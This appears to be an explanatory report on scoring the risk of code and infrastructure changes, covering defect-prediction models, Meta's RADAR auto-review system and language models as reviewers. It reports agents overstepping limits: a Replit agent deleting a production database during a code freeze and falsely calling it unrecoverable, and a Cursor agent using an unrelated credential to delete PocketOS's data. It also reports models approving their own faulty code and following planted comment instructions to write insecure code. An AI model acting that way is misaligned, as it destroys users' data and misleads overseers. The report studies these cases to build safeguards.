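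The February outage happened during this programme, and the clean-up task was meant to replace a risky manual procedure. The task withdrew address blocks in sequence, at about 22 a minute, so withdrawing all 4,306 would have taken more than three hours. Tuber and Trumic plan a circuit breaker that halts unusually fast or broad withdrawals. A breaker that tripped at 100 blocks would have stopped the task in under five minutes, long before an engineer found it.

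A blast-radius score should therefore include the route by which a change reaches users. For each route, a team can record the share of users that a change reaches in the first ten minutes, which might be 1% for a staged software release and 100% for a global configuration system. Turning off Cloudflare's testing tool would have scored close to zero on size but 100% on this measure.

### Deletions that nobody submitted for review

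All of this assumes there is a change to score. An agent with access to a live system can instead run a command directly, as one did with `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club, which leaves nothing for a reviewer or scoring program to check beforehand.

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building apps by describing them to an AI, deleted the live database of an app that SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent nine days building. SaaStr's account lists 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles among the losses. The company had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the program, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent wrote that the data could not be recovered, but Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, recovered it himself.

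heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports Lemkin's clarification that the data were real but the app was a demonstration, so the stakes were lower than the headlines suggested. It also identifies the design fault as a single database for previews, testing and production, which meant that any experiment ran on live data. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

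In April 2026, an AI agent interrupted businesses by deleting the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, that was working on a routine task in the test environment when a login credential did not match. The agent looked for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to tell Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete the storage volume that held the database.

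The deletion took nine seconds and one request. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too, and the most recent copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

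When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its earlier actions is weak evidence of what caused them. The action is not in dispute, because Railway published the same request in its reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and used its own systems to recover the database, neither of which Crane knew when he wrote. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete and quoted Crane's announcement of 27 April, three days after the deletion. The regular backups had looked lost because the deletion request had hidden them along with the volume.

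Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the credential. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and complains that Railway's credentials cannot be limited by task or environment. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, including some restricted to one project and environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a credential did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. A credential limited to the test environment would have prevented this deletion. But of the types Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside apps acting on a user's behalf has detailed permissions, and nothing in his description suggests that Crane could have made an ordinary credential that managed only web addresses.

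### Protection at the point of deletion

Written instructions failed in both cases. SaaStr's agent had been warned eleven times, and the PocketOS agent had a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A protection that must hold has to be built into the system that carries out the deletion, so that it applies to every request, however the agent sends it.

Railway's design shows why the location of a safeguard matters. Users who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately, and the agent used the API. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. Prisma has a partial safeguard, like Railway's earlier one. Since August 2025, its command-line tool has detected when a popular coding agent is running it and guarded the command that empties a database. This helps when an agent uses that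 command, but an agent that sends instructions directly to the database bypasses the check.

Unlike a confirmation prompt, a delay still works when a tired person approves without reading, but someone has to notice the mistake within 48 hours. A delay also fails if the agent's credential can cancel it, so only a different account should be able to shorten the delay or turn off deletion protection.

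Narrow credentials limit what a mistaken agent can reach. A team should assume that an agent may use any credential stored on the machine where it works, whatever the credential was for, and should therefore keep production credentials elsewhere.

Backups should be stored in a separate location with separate credentials, so that no single request can delete both the data and the copy. The age of the latest backup determines how much data is at risk. A company with nightly backups can lose a day of records, while PocketOS faced losing three months. Teams should also practise restoring backups, because otherwise their estimate of *T* is a guess. During the emergency, neither Lemkin's agent nor Crane could identify which copies existed.

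### The four changes by reversibility

The table uses the invented figures from the first section, with harm in user-hours. The last column assumes that the company catches the fault while only 1% of users have the new version, and that recovery takes as long as before.

| Change | What must be restored | Time to recover | Harm if wrong | Harm if caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rename | Code | 1 hour | 100,000 | 1,000 |
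| B: timeout | One value | 2 hours | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| C: database | Data | 24 hours, or never | 24,000,000 | 24,000,000 |
| D: rewrite | Code, and any data it wrote | 4 hours | 1,000 | 10 |

A, the 4,000-file codemod, is easy to revert on the first day. After a week, colleagues will have edited many of the same files, and a plain revert will conflict with their work. Running the codemod in the opposite direction may then be simpler.

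Gradual release helps B the most. If B has a 5% chance of being wrong, gradual release cuts its expected harm from 20,000 user-hours to 200, the same as D's without gradual release. But B's worst failure, an overload caused by retries, may not appear at the 1% stage, because it needs many machines using the new timeout at once, probably at a busy hour. It would be sensible to hold B at an intermediate stage through the daily peak.

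For D, a release to 1% of the 500 users would reach five people, who may never trigger the fault. The company could instead run the old and new modules on the same inputs, compare the results, and show users only the old module's output until the two agree. If the new module writes to a database, its writes should go to a separate copy during the trial, since reverting the code would not correct bad records.

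Gradual release does not help with C, because Terraform cannot replace 1% of a database. Terraform has a setting that creates the replacement before deleting the original, but it does not copy the records. The team has to treat C as a migration: build the new database beside the old one, copy the data, move the services over, and delete the old database last. The plan for that final step will still contain a deletion and need a person's approval, but by then the reviewer can check that the new database has the records and that nothing is using the old one.

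## Predicting which changes will cause an incident

Size, reach, Terraform actions and recovery time mostly describe how much harm a change could do. The expected-harm formula also includes *p*, the probability that the change is wrong, which so far has been a guess. A company with good records can estimate *p* more accurately by training a statistical model on its past changes and the incidents they caused.

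### Learning from past changes

Building such a model takes five steps.

1. Collect a large number of past changes.
2. Label each one according to whether it caused an incident.
3. Describe each change with a list of numbers, called features, such as how many files it edits. The values must date from the moment of the merge, because a file's later history would give away the answer.
4. Fit a formula that turns the features into a risk score, so that the changes that caused incidents tend to score highest.
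5. Test the formula on other changes, preferably later ones, by ranking them and counting how many of the harmful ones are near the top.

A common choice of formula is logistic regression:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

The left side is the odds of an incident, the *x*s are the features, and the *b*s are the fitted weights. Each feature multiplies the odds. Suppose an ordinary change has odds of 1 to 1,000, an earlier incident in one of its files multiplies them by six, and editing core code doubles them. A change with both features has odds of 12 to 1,000, or a probability of about 1.2%.

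According to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, by Kamei and colleagues, Audris Mockus and David Weiss estimated in 2000 the probability that a modification request, which could contain many changes, would introduce a defect into the software of the 5ESS network switch. Kim and colleagues later classified single changes as buggy or clean, which *ReDef* (2025) treats as the origin of just-in-time defect prediction. The name refers to the timing of the warning, which arrives while the author still remembers the change. *KG-Commit* (2026) notes that the features used by Kamei and colleagues are now standard. They include the number of lines and files changed, the history of those files, and the author's experience.

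The labels, which record whether each past change caused an incident, are the hardest part to get right. Researchers commonly use the SZZ algorithm, which starts from a bug fix and traces the corrected lines back to the change that last edited them. If the short timeout in Change B causes failures, and a team fixes them by adding a retry to another service, SZZ wrongly attributes the failures to the last change to that other service. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) warns that the accuracy of this kind of tracing may be extremely low. Meta has better labels because its staff investigate each incident and record what triggered it.

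### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta built its model to relax code freezes, which it imposes when an outage would be especially damaging or when few engineers are available to fix it. At first, a freeze stopped every diff. Later, experts listed the risky folders, and Meta held back only the diffs that touched them. Mockus and colleagues tested this list on past diffs. It would have held back 27.3% of diffs and caught 38% of the SEVs, Meta's word for recorded incidents. A logistic regression that held back the same number of diffs would have caught 60.8%.

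The most useful feature by far was whether an earlier SEV-causing diff had touched any of the same files. Diffs with more reviewers and better-tested files had a *higher* predicted risk, probably because engineers sense which code is dangerous and check it more carefully. The model's weights can therefore help rank diffs by risk, but they don't show how to make a diff safer. Mockus and colleagues could not deploy a model that seemed to recommend fewer reviews, but because many features overlap, they could choose a set that predicted about as well and implied more sensible advice.

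In the winter 2023 freeze, the model held back 16% of diffs. Developers landed about a third of these anyway after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more diffs landed and SEVs fell by 52%. Mockus and colleagues credit the model, but a comparison of two winters cannot rule out other causes.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models that read the code would do better, comparing several at Meta's four gating levels. Green holds back no diffs, the weekend level holds back the riskiest 5%, and yellow holds back 10%. Red, used for periods such as Black Friday, holds back 50%. The models trained on diffs from January 2022 to May 2023. The test used about 181,000 diffs from the following July to October, with 305 SEVs. The table shows the share of those SEVs that each model would have caught.

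| Model | Weekend (5%) | Yellow (10%) | Red (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, not fine-tuned | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| StarBERT | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

StarBERT is a BERT language model, a type that classifies text but does not write it, while the two Llama models are generative. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on past diffs, each followed by a 1 if it had caused a SEV or a 0 if it had not. The score for a new diff is the probability that the model assigns to a 1. iDiffLlama has fewer than half the parameters of iCodeLlama but had also been trained on Meta's old diffs, which Abreu and colleagues think explains its lead.

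iDiffLlama would have caught 80 incidents (SEVs) at the weekend level, compared with 57 for the regression. At the yellow level, iDiffLlama would have caught 129 and the regression 85, and at the red level, 270 and 258. On diffs from another part of Meta, iDiffLlama caught 21.9% of 160 SEVs at the weekend level, compared with 11.9% for that organisation's own regression.

"Caught" only means that Meta would have held the diff back. If the developer merges the same diff on Monday, users still have an outage, although the delay is useful if more people are there to repair it.

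By August 2025, the production score came from a fine-tuned Llama model that used both the code and information about the diff, according to Meta (2025). Adams and colleagues give an example of its performance in which flagging 10% of all diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. That would be a clear improvement on 42%, but they do not report a test.

### Most flagged changes are harmless

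In Abreu and colleagues' test data, only about one diff in 600 caused a SEV, so even a good model mostly flags harmless diffs. The results for iDiffLlama include the incident rate in each part of its ranking.

| Position in the ranking | Diffs | SEVs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,050 | 80 | 1 in 110 |
| Next 5% | 9,050 | 49 | 1 in 180 |
| Next 40% | 72,400 | 141 | 1 in 510 |
| Safest 50% | 90,500 | 35 | 1 in 2,600 |

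More than 99% of the diffs that the weekend level holds back would have done no harm. The ranking is more useful for finding low-risk diffs, because the half it ranks safest has less than a quarter of the average incident rate. RADAR uses the score this way, to identify diffs that may not need a human reviewer.

The general rule is

precision = *rπ* ÷ (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Here *r* is recall, *π* is the base rate (the share of all changes that cause incidents), and *f* is the share of harmless changes that the model wrongly flags. If *r* and *f* stay the same while incidents become rarer, precision falls. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate of the data it was measured on.

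### Prime Video's model

Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, report a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788 at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. About 5% of commits to production there lead to an incident that requires a formal report. If the test data had been half risky and half safe, these results would imply *f* = 6.3%, and at the real base rate the precision would be

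0.788 × 0.05 ÷ (0.788 × 0.05 + 0.063 × 0.95) ≈ 40%

That correction is not needed because the data already had the real proportions, with 149 risky commits and 2,831 safe ones. The model caught about 117 of the risky commits and raised about 9 false alarms, so its false-positive rate *f* is about 0.33%. With the same error rates at Meta's base rate of 0.17%, precision would still be about 29%.

The model uses only the change itself. Kurup and colleagues left out the author's record and the project's history, partly for privacy and partly because new projects have no history. Claude Sonnet 3.7 measured features such as code complexity and the number of lines changed, and ordinary style checkers counted style violations. XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, then calculated the score. Removing the size measures made no real difference, and a model that used only those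 measures had a precision of just 0.541 and a recall of 0.608. Code complexity was a much better predictor than the length of the edit.

Asking a language model to judge whether a change was risky worked badly. Given the change, the features and six labelled examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 77.9% of the risky commits, but only 15.7% of the commits it flagged were risky. The two Llama models at Meta also did poorly until they were fine-tuned. Sonnet 4.5 is now old, and a current model might do better.

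XGBoost's results are suspiciously good. Kurup and colleagues split the commits at random, so the model could train on a commit from June and then be tested on a similar one from May. Abreu and colleagues split theirs by date, which is closer to real use. In Kurup and colleagues' data, the risky commits came from the 40 packages most often involved in incidents, but the paper does not explain how the researchers chose the safe ones. If many came from other packages, the model may partly have learned to recognise packages. Logistic regression on the same features reached a precision of only 0.116. XGBoost may have found a real pattern that a simpler model cannot express, or it may have benefited from near-duplicate commits in the training and test sets.

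Even if the results hold up, the model could not simply replace a freeze. It would clear about 2,850 of the 2,980 commits, and roughly one in 90 of those would still cause an incident. If Prime Video released 100 cleared commits during a football match, the chance of at least one incident would be about two in three, assuming independent faults. Kurup and colleagues suggest that the model could shrink freezes substantially without compromising safety, which seems too optimistic when many commits are released. They plan to test it during live events in shadow mode, where it scores real changes without affecting them, and then run a controlled trial.

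### Percentiles are not probabilities

Meta expresses its score as a percentile. Adams and colleagues use P20 for the threshold that only the lowest-risk 20% of diffs meet. To set a cut-off, Mockus and colleagues ran the model on three to six months of past diffs and found the raw score that the desired share of them exceeded.

A percentile ranks a change's risk against that of other changes and does not measure its probability of failure. The riskiest tenth of Meta's test diffs caused a SEV only 0.7% of the time, so a diff at the 90th percentile is far less than 90% likely to cause one. If agents made every change twice as likely to cause an incident and the team recalculated its cut-offs, P50 would still pass half of all diffs, but those diffs would cause twice as many incidents.

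Raw scores can also overstate risk. Because SEVs are so rare, Abreu and colleagues trained their models on a sample with one harmful diff for every five harmless ones. A model that learned those proportions perfectly would give probabilities that are far too high in real use. To correct a score, a team can convert it to odds and multiply by the ratio of the real odds of an incident to the odds in the sample, which is about 0.0017 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0085. A raw score of 0.5 then becomes 0.8%, and a score of 0.9 becomes 7%.

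If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the changes it gives a 20% probability of being faulty turn out to be faulty. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a team groups the predictions by probability, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed fault rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gives 90 changes a probability of 10% and nine are faulty, and gives another ten changes 80% and four are faulty, the ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%.

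Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, measured the calibration of three published models on two open-source projects. DeepJIT, a neural network that reads code and commit messages, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 33% on one project and 35% on the other. CodeBERT4JIT, a language model, had 8% and 12%. LApredict, a logistic regression that relies mainly on the number of lines added, was the best calibrated, with 3% and 9%.

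A low ECE does not make a model useful. In Qt, one of the projects, 8% of commits were defective. A model that gave every commit a probability of 8% would have an ECE close to zero but could not rank commits by risk. An average error of three percentage points would also be about 18 times Meta's base rate of incidents.

Shahini and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities afterwards. Platt scaling, which fits a small logistic regression to the model's output on separate data, helped the two neural models considerably and LApredict very little. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, gave mixed results. A team can skip these corrections if it only wants to hold back its riskiest 5% of changes, because only their order matters. But multiplying *p* by harm requires accurate probabilities, which a team with enough past incidents can take from a table of observed rates like the one for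 iDiffLlama.

### When AI writes the changes

Abreu and colleagues' data end in October 2023, before coding agents were in wide use. Several features in Meta's models describe the person doing the work, and their meaning changes when an agent does it instead.

| Feature | For a person | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of diffs the author has landed | Experience | A bot account may have thousands, while a developer's account describes someone who may not have read the code |
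| Whether the author created the file | Knowledge of its design | The agent may have no memory of creating it |
| Time from first draft to merge | A long time suggests a hard problem | Hard and easy changes may both take minutes |
| Length of the test plan | Care | A long plan takes the agent no effort |

When an agent writes the change, losing author experience as a predictor may matter less than expected. In Mockus and colleagues' regression, the author's earlier work on the same files added almost nothing once the other features were included. The strongest feature, an earlier SEV in the same files, is a property of the code, so its meaning doesn't change when an agent makes the edit.

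The relation between the remaining features and incidents may also change. *KG-Commit*, citing work by McIntosh and Kamei, reports that it drifts even when people write all the code. Agents' commits also look different. *Agent or Human?* (2026) compared them with human commits from the same repositories and period, and found that they differed most in commit message length. Claude Code and Copilot also changed more lines per file. A model that uses commit messages or line counts could misjudge agents' commits even if they were no more dangerous.

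AI-generated code may also have different faults from human-written code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that AI models produced fewer defective samples than developers in Python but many more in Java. Meta's regression includes the programming language as a feature, with weights learned from people's mistakes. The AI models in that comparison are at least a year old, so this pattern may no longer hold.

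Some evidence suggests that agents' changes fail less often than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to introduce bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32% lower than for human commits. When a person later fixed a bug in a file, Claude Code had made the previous commit to that file only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. This measure leaves out bugs that an agent fixed, and it would also be low if agents mostly edited files where bugs are rare.

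None of this shows whether a risk score ranks agents' changes correctly, and there appears to be no published test of that. Meta applies its score to AI-written diffs in RADAR, but together with several other checks, so RADAR's results do not isolate the score's effect. Kurup and colleagues argue that their features remain valid for AI-generated code because complexity and style are properties of the change, whoever wrote it. They did not test this, and it is doubtful for style. At Prime Video, a model that used only style violations and the type of change reached a precision of 0.759, perhaps because careless style and careless logic occur together in code written by people. An agent that runs a style checker before submitting removes the violations without fixing any faulty logic.

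A company could test whether risk scores work as well on agents' changes as on people's by scoring agents' changes for some months without acting on the scores. It would then compare the share of incidents the scores would have caught in each group. At one incident per 600 changes, collecting 50 incidents would take about 30,000 agent changes. Reverts are more frequent, so they would give an earlier but less reliable answer. The company would also have to know which changes agents wrote, which is hard when many agents work through developers' own accounts.

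### The four changes by predicted risk

At Meta, Nagappan and Rigby define risk as the likelihood that a change will introduce a defect after landing. This definition does not include the defect's severity. Incident labels reflect severity slightly, because the company records only faults that are serious enough, but a brief disruption and the loss of a database each count as one incident.

The table shows how a perfect predictor would score the four example changes. The scores combine the invented probabilities from the first section with an invented chance that a fault in each change would be serious enough to count as an incident.

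| Change | Chance it is wrong | Chance a fault counts as an incident | Probability of an incident | Expected harm (user-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rename | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 100 |
| B: timeout | 5% | 80% | 4% | 20,000 |
| C: database | 5% | 100% | 5% | 1,200,000 |
| D: rewrite | 20% | 10% | 2% | 200 |

B and C have nearly the same score, although C's expected harm is 60 times as large. If C's author had studied the plan and cut the chance of a mistake to 0.2%, C would rank far below D but still have 240 times D's expected harm.

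A real model would make other mistakes. Meta's regression would probably rank A near the top for risk, because the number of files raises its score and some of the 4,000 were almost certainly involved in an earlier SEV. A language model might recognise a harmless rename, but the diff would probably not fit in its input. C edits one line, perhaps in a file with no recorded incidents, so the regression could easily rank it among the safest changes. Prime Video's model was trained only on Java, Kotlin and TypeScript, so it has no basis for scoring a Terraform file.

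Training a model to predict severity as well would help with ordinary incidents but much less with C, because a company that has lost a production database once or twice has too few examples to train on. The rule that sends every deletion of a stateful resource to a person doesn't depend on past examples.

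## Combining the measures into one decision

Each measure catches some dangerous changes and misses others, so a team needs a rule for turning several numbers into one decision. The team can add the numbers and compare the total with a threshold, or it can use gates, setting a separate limit for each measure and sending any change that fails one of them to a person. The choice matters most for changes like C, which look harmless by most measures but disastrous by one or two.

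### Weighted sums and gates

A weighted sum puts each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ

The table shows the four example changes scored this way, with each of five measures weighted 0.2. Size is the number of edited lines divided by 500, capped at 1. Reach is the share of modules affected, including those with hidden links, and recovery time is measured as a fraction of a day. The predicted risk values are made up, as a guess at what a realistic incident model would produce. A person reviews any change that scores 0.5 or more.

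| Measure | A: rename | B: timeout | C: database | D: rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reach | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Destroys stored data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery time | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Predicted risk | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted sum** | **0.56** | **0.28** | **0.48** | **0.40** |

The sum sends only A, the harmless rename, to a human reviewer. C destroys a production database and still passes without review, because its tiny size and low predicted risk offset the maximum score on two other measures. If C had also reformatted 50 lines of comments, its size score would have risen to 0.1 and its total to 0.50, and a person would have reviewed it.

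A gate on destroyed data stops C whatever its other values. But putting a gate on every measure stops too many changes. With limits of 500 lines and 100 modules, all four changes would go to a human reviewer. If each of five gates wrongly stops 10% of harmless changes, and their mistakes are independent, together they send about 41% of harmless changes (1 − 0.9⁵) to review. Gates therefore suit the few conditions that require review however well a change scores on the other measures.

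Offsetting is sometimes correct. The expected-harm formula multiplies *p* by *H*, so a very low *p* is meant to offset a large *H*, and this works if both estimates are accurate. But if an incident model underestimates *p* for C, that one error would cancel a correct warning about the data. A gate avoids this problem because it checks only whether the plan deletes a database.

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proves when the two rules agree. If every signal is 0 or 1 and each can occur alone, the sum makes the same decisions as the gates exactly when its threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. With a higher threshold, a change that triggers only the lowest-weighted signal gets through. A team can also turn a single measure into a gate by giving it a weight at least as high as the threshold. The repaired Terraform policy does this for deletions of unlisted resources.

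Zabolotnii also compared the rules on 174 constructed file edits by a coding agent, half of them harmful. Some of the harmful edits wrote outside the permitted folders, and others hid a password or disabled tests. With weights and a threshold from one vendor's introductory example, the sum let through 80 of the 87 harmful edits. With a much lower threshold, it matched the gates in every case.

Neither the gates nor the tuned sum helps with a fault that no detector recognises. When a model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the detectors, both let through the same 35 of 79 harmful edits. Some of these were unfair tests, such as placeholder passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose. Without them, both still missed 16 of 62. For C, a gate on destroyed data is useless unless some tool reads the Terraform plan.

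### How RADAR sorts changes

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues describe in detail, is a working system of gates. A diff that fails any gate goes to a human reviewer. RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the diff, because the later requirements depend on the author.

| Requirement | Deterministic codemod | AI codemod | Agent runbook | Human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
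| Approval of the source | The codemod itself | The codemod's configuration | The runbook | Role, experience and on-call duty |
| Clean 60-day record | No | No | Yes | No |
| Daily cap on diffs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Default risk-score limit | None | P20 | P20, or P50 if on an approved list | P5 |
| Language-model review of each diff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Diffs from deterministic codemods get the fewest checks. Once engineers have reviewed and approved the codemod, its diffs skip both the risk score and the language model. This follows the principle of reviewing the transformation instead of its output, but it makes the safety of those diffs depend almost entirely on that one review. RADAR checks every diff from an AI codemod because the codemod can produce a different edit each time.

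RACER, an agent at Meta, carries out routine coding tasks using runbooks, which are prompts each written in advance for one type of change, such as removing unused code or moving to a new framework. At the time of the study, RACER was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

To qualify, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and had few diffs reverted or rejected by humans. It must also have landed a minimum number of diffs, which Adams and colleagues do not specify. This minimum matters because incidents are rare. At one incident per 600 diffs, the rate in Meta's 2023 test data, a runbook of average risk would have about an 85% chance of landing 100 diffs without an incident. The revert and rejection rates are probably more informative, since both events happen more often.

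Meta also limits each runbook to between 10 and 2,000 diffs a day, which limits the damage a runbook can do if it starts producing faulty code before someone notices. A denylist permanently blocks particular runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", because Meta wants people to oversee changes to its testing systems.

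Some exclusions apply whatever the risk score. RADAR leaves open-source code to human reviewers, along with code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and any diff that needs additional reviews. It also excludes human-written diffs that contain certain phrases or touch certain files.

The next gate is the Diff Risk Score, where a lower percentile is a stricter limit. The limit is strictest for people because they may submit anything, while a runbook covers one narrow task and has a track record. Some AI-written code also falls under the strictest limit, because RADAR treats an agent's work as human-authored when a developer submits it under their own name.

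Finally, a language model checks the diff for safe kinds of edit, such as formatting, comments, logging and unused code, and for signs of risk, such as bugs, security faults and substantial structural changes. RADAR accepts the diff only if the model reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and finds no sign of risk. Adams and colleagues are unclear about whether edits that change what the program does can pass. In one passage, every edit must fall into a safe category, but in another the model can also approve functional changes that it judges correct and low-risk.

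An approved diff from an automated source lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose diff passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it later. If the diff also passes a stricter set of checks, nobody has to review it.

Each organisation within Meta can adjust these limits. One has loosened the risk-score limit for automated diffs so much that it effectively relies on the language model instead, which makes the model's judgement much more important.

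### RADAR's results

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or about 62%. At its peak, it reviewed 25,000 diffs in a day. The diffs it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other diffs.

The two rates are weak evidence that automated review is as safe as human review. RADAR accepts the diffs that its gates rate safest and leaves the rest to people, so its diffs should have fewer incidents even if its reviews catch nothing.

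Selection alone can create a large gap in incident rates between flagged and unflagged diffs. In Adams and colleagues' example, the risk score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged diffs therefore have 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 times the average incident rate, and the unflagged diffs have 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44 times the average. The unflagged rate is about one thirteenth of the flagged rate, even with no difference in how the two groups were reviewed.

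A P50 limit divides diffs into a riskier half and a safer half. In the 2023 test of iDiffLlama, the riskier half caused nearly eight times as many incidents as the safer half. RADAR's other gates further favour edits to comments and unused code, which can hardly cause an outage. Together, these effects could plausibly explain most or all of the factor of 50.

The denominator is also a problem, because Adams and colleagues divide by the diffs that RADAR reviewed rather than those it landed. They do not explain how they treated the 200,000 or so that it reviewed but did not land. People may have reviewed and landed these diffs, or their authors may have abandoned them. If only diffs that RADAR landed could count as failures, dividing by those diffs would make RADAR's incident rate about one thirty-first of the rate for other diffs, and its revert rate more than half the rate for other diffs.

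Experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Their conclusion is more relevant than the overall rates because it concerns what human review would have added. However, they work for the company that built the system, and they made this judgement after the incidents had happened. The number of incidents may also be small, since RADAR's rate would imply only about 18 if other diffs still caused one incident per 600.

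After Meta relaxed the risk-score limit from P25 to P50, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs, and 26.31% of diffs passed its verification step for human authors. Adams and colleagues conclude that the change let more diffs through without making Meta's software less safe. But they don't report the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the two periods, so readers can't check either claim. They also don't explain how 26% of diffs passed verification when the default limit for human authors is 5%. Some organisations may have loosened the limit, or the figure may exclude diffs that failed earlier checks.

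RADAR is also reported to have reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which is impossible because no duration can fall by more than 100%. DX's *what are code reviews even for*, a newsletter article, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. That is a reasonable guess, but Adams and colleagues do not give the two medians. They also report a 35% reduction in the time a diff spends in review. Both comparisons are with diffs that people reviewed, which were probably harder.

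A fairer test would take diffs that pass every gate and send a random half to human reviewers anyway. Incidents are too rare, at 18 per half a million diffs, for even a very large trial to compare their rates precisely, but it could compare reverts. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta on more than 15,000 diffs from the riskiest 5%. The trial assigned an extra reviewer to some of them. The share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk limit rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. Because the assignment was random, the extra review very likely caused the difference. But the trial's outcome was the risk score, so it does not establish that the extra reviewers prevented incidents.

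### Language models as reviewers

RADAR's last gate depends on a language model's assessment of the diff, and Adams and colleagues do not report how often that assessment is right. A confidence of 8 out of 10 may not mean an 80% chance that the diff is safe. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) examines confidence scores calculated for code that models have revised, which differ from ratings that models state in their output. It argues that a single score for a whole revision is a poor guide, because most of the text involves trivial choices and the uncertainty is in a few edits. A reviewer faces the same difficulty with a one-line mistake in a long, tidy diff. A team can check its model's calibration by comparing the model's stated confidence in past diffs with how often those diffs were reverted.

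The model's rating can also depend on whether it has just written the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote repairs for Python projects and rated their correctness. When GPT-5 rated its own repairs in a new conversation, its AUROC (the chance that a random correct repair gets a higher rating than a random faulty one) was 0.99. When it wrote and rated a repair in one response, AUROC fell to 0.89, mostly because it gave its faulty repairs higher ratings.

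In another experiment by Khullar and colleagues, the project's comments included instructions to write insecure code. A model that had followed these instructions was up to five times as likely to approve the code when rating it in the same conversation. Telling a model that it had written a patch, without showing the patch as its own earlier output, usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Starting a new conversation for the review therefore removes most of this bias and takes little extra work.

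The problem would be harder if models recognised their own code and favoured it even in a new conversation, but they seem to be poor at recognising it. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models single solutions to small programming problems and asked each whether it had written them. Corrected for each model's tendency to answer yes or no, accuracy was 49% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. When shown two solutions, most models claimed the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured its own solutions when judging quality, but the preference disappeared once the researchers removed comments and standardised variable names.

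Some preference for a model's own work is also justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favour their own answers more, largely because those answers are better. Harmful preference, where a model favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on tasks the model did badly itself, which are also the tasks where its code most needs a good reviewer.

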